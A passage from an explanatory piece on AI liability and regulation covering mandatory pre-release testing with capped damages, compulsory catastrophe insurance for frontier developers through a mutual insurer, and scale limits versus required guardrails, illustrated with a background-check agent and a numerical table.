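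A developer has less reason to test an algorithm before release if it can't owe more in damages than it earns. Suppose an algorithm would earn 100 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,500. With full liability, releasing it untested would cost an average of 150 in damages, so the developer tests it first. If damages are capped at 100, the average cost is only 10, and the developer may release it untested. The cap no longer matters after a test, because a developer that knows the harm will occur has nothing to gain from a release when damages would take all its revenue.

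Guerreiro and colleagues therefore combine mandatory testing with liability. The developer then chooses the right level of novelty and releases only algorithms that do more good than harm, without needing approval. The main drawback is that testing delays algorithms that are safe enough to release immediately, but this loss is small if testing is short compared with the algorithm's useful life.

The result assumes that a test reveals all the harm and that the developer then pays for exactly that harm, up to the limit. Testing the background-check agent on a few thousand old cases could show how often it confuses people with the same name. A test is much less likely to reveal a rare disaster, and testing can itself be dangerous, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

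### Which companies must insure

A government could also require AI companies to insure against the harm they do to others. Trout compares two versions of this requirement.

The one he rejects would cover many developers and deployers for many kinds of harm, with limits of around $100 million. He expects insurers to compete for this business, charge too little and learn the real risks only as claims come in. He also expects them to exclude catastrophes wherever the law allows, and the largest companies to use captives, which are insurers they own themselves.

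Trout would instead require only the few most advanced developers to insure, and only against specified catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and cover from a captive insurer that insured only its parent company would not count. Insurers told him that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of that amount each year. He doubts that they would offer much more than $500 million, so he wants the government to encourage developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers refused, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly.

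Members of a mutual insurer share one another's losses, so each has a reason to watch the others, and their engineers could help assess the risks. Under a negligence rule, though, a mutual that insured the whole industry might save money by keeping standards low, because courts often judge care by industry practice. Trout therefore prefers strict liability.

He concedes that insurers will struggle to tell which developers are safer. Even so, premiums based on company size would make larger deployments cost more, which would limit how much companies deploy even if it didn't make them more careful. Insurers could also refuse to cover companies that skipped basic precautions.

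Trout's narrow requirement wouldn't help the job applicant, because the background-check company isn't a frontier developer and a wrongly reported conviction isn't a catastrophe. The Texas results suggest that requiring small companies to carry insurance can reduce ordinary harm to outsiders, if insurers can tell careful companies from careless ones.

### Limits on scale and required guardrails

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations in choosing between lawsuits and direct rules: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. The background-check company might be unable to pay for the harm it causes, and its victims might not sue, so both of these considerations favour a rule. But the company knows its own agent better than a regulator does, which favours liability.

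A regulator could limit how much a company deploys. In the earlier two-party example, a deployer whose sandbox protected only the deployer expanded to a scale of 8. The table shows what various limits would do.

| Limit on scale | Gain to deployer | Harm to outsiders | Net social benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 14 | 4 | 10 |

Outsiders gain from every reduction in activity, but a limit below 4 blocks so much useful activity that society would be better off with no limit. The regulator has to know what each unit is worth to the deployer to choose the best limit, 6, and this is the information that courts lack. A charge of 2 per unit would lead the deployer to choose 6 without a limit, and the regulator needs to know only the harm to set the charge.

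Limits on capability can also block beneficial uses. In a numerical example from Guerreiro and colleagues, the best level of novelty is 0.16 if everyone must receive the algorithm at once, but 10.7 if the developer can test it first and withdraw it if it proves harmful. A ban on anything above 0.16 would block a far more useful algorithm that testing could have made safe to try. The case for a ban is stronger when a failed test could be catastrophic, or when nobody can withdraw a model after release.

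A law could instead address displacement directly by requiring guardrails that protect outsiders as well as the deployer. If the deployer in the table had to add a guardrail that halved outsiders' losses per unit, the deployer would still operate at a scale of 8. Harm to outsiders would fall from 16 to 8, as it would under a limit of 4, but without any loss of useful activity. The requirement is worth having if the guardrail costs less than 8, including the value of any harmless work it blocks. The deployer would not install it voluntarily, however little it cost, because all the benefit goes to other people.

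For background checks, such a rule might require the second piece of identification mentioned earlier. The filter would then have to be tested on applicants' records, not just on commands that could damage the company's files. It would also delay some accurate reports, and an applicant with a clean record could lose a job because her report arrived late.
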